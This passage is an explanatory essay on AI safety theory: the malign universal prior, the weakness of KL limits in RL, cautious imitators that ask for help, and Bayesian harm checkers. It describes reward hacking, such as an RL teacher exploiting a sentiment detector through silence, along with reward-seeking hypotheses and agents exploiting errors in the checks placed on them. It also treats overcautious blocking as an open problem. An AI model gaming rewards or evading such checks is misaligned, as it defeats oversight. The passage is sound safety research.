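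In the online exchange *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, the argument's author retells it as a story. A civilisation discovers that its physics amounts to a tiny program and uses a small part of its resources to influence whoever might be using that program to make predictions. A critic objects that agents inside a program can't observe how it writes its output. If 80 instructions might each write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are $3^{80}$ equally likely rules. Guessing the right one takes about 127 bits, the same as specifying it directly, so the agents' intelligence saves no bits.

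The author replies that the agents can ignore most of these rules, which would never produce anything meaningful, and can act on many of the others at once, for example by building vast numbers of cameras or creating signals at unusually high energies. A rule that happens to read one ordinary camera on an old planet is also very unlikely, and the author thinks it is less likely than a rule that picks up a deliberate signal.

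*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* also objects that no computer can run the universal prior, so agents inside a program can't run it or simulate anyone who does. A reply to the post points out that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so the agents may be able to predict a decision-maker without repeating all the decision-maker's calculations.

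A later post, *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, suggests that the argument could work but depends on demanding conditions. The agents' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have room for a huge amount of computation, and the agents have to care about influencing other universes. Each important decision that passes without interference lowers the weight of hypotheses that predicted interference. The post concludes that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

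Readers of that post also discuss a version of the prior that a computer could run, because it includes only programs up to a certain length and running time. One reader finds it reassuring that this version has a limit on its total prediction error. Another replies that a program could stay accurate for any length of time and then make one false prediction. The second reader is right that the limit leaves room for one very bad prediction, as it does for Solomonoff's full mixture, but that doesn't show that any such program would have much weight.

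The argument applies to trained models only as an analogy, because no neural network is large enough to simulate a universe. A network could learn from ordinary text to imitate a deceptive person, without containing a civilisation that had evolved to deceive it.

### Staying close to an imitator

After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning to train a model further to earn high rewards. Because unwanted behaviour can also earn high rewards, they usually limit the new model's KL divergence from the base model. The base model imitates people, so a model that stays close to it should avoid things people would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this protection is weak in unprecedented situations.

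One reason is that the limit compares the new model with the base model, which imitates people, instead of with the people themselves. Suppose the people never delete a company's backups, but the base model does so with probability 0.001. The base model is still a good imitation, since the people's behaviour has a KL divergence of only about 0.001 nats from it. A new model that also deletes the backups with probability 0.001 has a divergence of zero from the base model but an infinite divergence from the people. A new model that always deletes them diverges from the base model by only $\ln 1000$, or 6.9 nats.

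The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that mixes all computable hypotheses about how people act. Take any event that has never happened, such as the first message from a new kind of device. For each hypothesis $\nu$, there is a twin $\nu'$ that makes the same predictions until the event and then takes whatever actions earn the most reward. The twin needs at most $\Delta$ extra bits, mainly to describe the event, the reward and a search for the best actions. Because the event hasn't happened, the twins have predicted the past equally well, and the data leave their odds unchanged:

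$$\frac{w(\nu'\mid\text{data})}{w(\nu\mid\text{data})}=\frac{w(\nu')}{w(\nu)}\ge 2^{-\Delta}$$

The combined weight of the reward-seeking twins is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the imitator's. A model that behaves like them after the event therefore diverges from the imitator by at most $\Delta$ bits over its lifetime. If $\Delta$ is 30, limiting this divergence to 30 bits (about 21 nats) would still allow the model to seek reward without restraint after the event.

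More training data helps very little. It can only make simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem is less worrying for someone who only samples text from an imitator. Twins with $2^{-30}$ of the weight would produce about one sample in a billion. Reinforcement learning is more dangerous because it searches for high-reward behaviour and makes that behaviour common.

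To test whether real models behave like this, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent could diverge from the base model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

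With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment detector scored as neutral, or 0.5 out of 1. The agent used much of its 20 nats on the first few silences, after which the base model itself predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 judged the base model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

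An allowance of 10 nats is enough for a model to do with certainty anything that the base model would do once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that share of real conversations include a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, this simple behaviour is more likely under the base model than among real teachers. But the experiment involved no unprecedented event, and language models' general tendency to repeat themselves could explain much of the result.

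### Asking when plausible hypotheses disagree

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its hypotheses' predictions, so each reward-seeking twin adds a little probability to harmful actions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a more cautious imitator that uses the lowest prediction instead of the average. It chooses each action as follows:

1. Weight every hypothesis about the demonstrator (the person it imitates) by its starting weight and how well it has predicted the demonstrator's actions.
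2. Rank the hypotheses by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the total for itself and those above it.
3. Give each possible action the lowest probability that any of the remaining hypotheses gives it.
4. These probabilities add up to 1 or less. Use any leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do, and update the weights with the answer.

Suppose two hypotheses remain about how a writer continues planning applications. For a bungalow in Norwich, both assign a probability of 0.98 to a genuine council file and 0.02 to a joke, so the imitator never asks the writer. For a bungalow on Neptune, one assigns 0.9 to the joke and 0.1 to the file, and the other does the reverse. The imitator gives each continuation the lower of its two probabilities, which is 0.1 for both, and asks the writer with the remaining probability of 0.8.

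As long as the true hypothesis is among those kept, the imitator never picks an action itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Also keeping a harmful hypothesis can only lower these probabilities and make the imitator ask the demonstrator more often. If the demonstrator's answer contradicts the harmful hypothesis, that hypothesis loses weight. An action's total probability can still be higher than the demonstrator's, because the demonstrator may pick the same action when asked. If the writer would choose the file for Neptune 10% of the time, the file appears 18% of the time, 10% from the imitator and 8% from the writer. But an action the demonstrator would never take still has probability zero while the true hypothesis is kept. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, it stays in the set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$.

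Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator in place of the base model during reinforcement learning. The new model would have to stay close to the probabilities from step 3. These are never higher than people's own, so the limit is at least as strict as one based on people's own probabilities. If people never delete the backups, the new model can't delete them either, because any chance of doing so would make the divergence infinite. It may have to ask for help when every action would break the limit.

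Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the cautious imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each hypothesis consisted of 12 numbers, each with three possible values, giving 531,441 hypotheses. With $\alpha=10^{-14}$, the imitator queried the agent an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client left. About three steps in eight involved a request for a restaurant, so the imitator queried the agent on about 4% of requests.

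This is much better than the general theorem guarantees. The theorem limits the expected sum, over all steps, of the cube of the probability of asking. With equal starting weights, the limit for this example would be about $2\times10^{50}$, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The theorem does show that the imitator asks less and less often in the long run.

### A bound on the probability of harm

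*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same set of hypotheses to check actions that another system proposes. For each action, the checker finds the highest probability of harm under any remaining hypothesis and blocks the action if it is above a chosen limit. If the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$ and $\alpha$ is less than $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, this highest probability is never below the true probability of harm.

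For example, three hypotheses might have weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and give an action harm probabilities of 0, 0.02 and 0.8. The average is

$$0.90\times0 + 0.09\times0.02 + 0.01\times0.8 = 0.0098$$

The highest estimate depends on which hypotheses remain. The second hypothesis has 0.09 out of a running total of 0.99, a ratio of about 0.091, and the third has 0.01 out of 1, a ratio of 0.01.

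| Method | Hypotheses used | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | All three | 0.0098 |
| Highest estimate, $\alpha=0.05$ | First two | 0.02 |
| Highest estimate, $\alpha=0.005$ | All three | 0.8 |

A checker with a limit of 0.05 would allow the action under the first two methods and block it under the third. Allowing the action means accepting an 80% chance of harm if the third hypothesis is true, and blocking it achieves nothing if the first is true. The developer has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing which is true. To be 95% sure of keeping a true hypothesis that started with a weight of 0.01, the developer would have to set $\alpha$ below 0.0005.

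For independent samples from a fixed source, Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't use a threshold. The checker multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its harm probability and uses the hypothesis with the largest product. In the example, that is the third hypothesis, so the estimate is again 0.8. With enough data, the estimate will be at least the true probability of harm. However, the proof assumes that any two hypotheses predict the data differently, so it doesn't cover hypotheses that differ only after prompts the source never produces. The threshold rule covers these too, because it doesn't require the data to distinguish the hypotheses.

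The threshold rule could also help with the two reporters. Bengio and colleagues compare a hypothesis about whether harm occurs with one about whether anyone records it. As long as the records are correct, the two fit the data equally well, so their relative odds don't change. With a small enough $\alpha$, the checker would very probably keep both and could block an action if either predicted harm. If tampering with the records is harmful under the true hypothesis, the checker could block the first attempt, before any example of tampering appears in the data.

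Bengio and colleagues tested the checkers on a simple game. A player repeatedly chose among ten actions with uncertain rewards, and too high a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. They ran 10,000 games for each setting. With a very small $\alpha$, the checker blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent. With intermediate values, the checker did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than one that used the average. The game is therefore weak evidence for using the highest estimate in practice, even though the true hypothesis was always available.

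A limit that seems low can also allow a lot of harm over time. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in a full 25-turn game would be about 93%.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more ambitious system, called Scientist AI, that would not act as an agent with goals. It would either have a training objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world or answer only counterfactual questions, which would give it less opportunity to influence events through its answers. The paper proposes using it as a research tool for building more capable AI, which it describes as particularly dangerous to attempt with agents. Removing goals would address the concern about deliberate manipulation, but it wouldn't by itself make predictions on novel prompts correct, since the human simulator's answers would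 still hide a theft even though it has no goals.

### The costs of caution

These guarantees require the true hypothesis to be in the set from the start. This was easy to arrange for the travel agent, but no list of programs is likely to contain an exact description of a real person, let alone of everyone who writes text for the web. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the assumption is often unrealistic. They think a close approximation might be enough, though they haven't proved it. If every hypothesis in the set makes the same mistake, the imitator will make it too instead of asking for help.

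It's also unclear how to apply the method to neural networks, because a trained network is one hypothesis and doesn't come with a list of alternatives and the weight each should get. Several networks trained with different random seeds could stand in for the list. But all 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models gave the same wrong answers about passive sentences, so the networks could all agree and still be wrong. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse such a substitute where a mistake could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the relevant possibilities. In 2024, they knew of no leading language model trained to be cautious in this way.

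Bengio and colleagues suggest training a network to estimate the weights of hypotheses and to find cautious ones quickly. This would make the calculation feasible, but the estimates would contain errors. An agent rewarded when its actions are approved might learn to exploit those errors, much as Cohen's teacher exploited a sentiment detector that gave silence half the maximum score.

A small $\alpha$ can also keep far-fetched hypotheses in the set. Suppose one of them predicts ordinary life perfectly but assigns a high probability of disaster to building the first footbridge from recycled plastic. Data about other bridges can't count against this hypothesis, so a checker that keeps it will block the footbridge. Bengio and colleagues list such excessive caution as an open problem. They suggest that having a person demonstrate safe actions could help, since building the footbridge without a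 disaster would refute the hypothesis.

Asking for help takes people's time, and a long text would lead to many questions. If a cautious language model had a 1% chance of asking before each token, it would have less than a 1% chance of finishing a 500-token document without asking. The person may not know the answer either. In the vault, the difficult cases are those where people can't tell whether the diamond is safe, so a person's answer could give more weight to the human simulator.

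A user who wants an Alignment Forum post from 2050 would have the same difficulty. Hypotheses that fit today's text could predict a genuine post, a joke or a forecast written today, so a cautious model would probably stop almost at once to ask how the genuine post continues, which nobody today could tell it.
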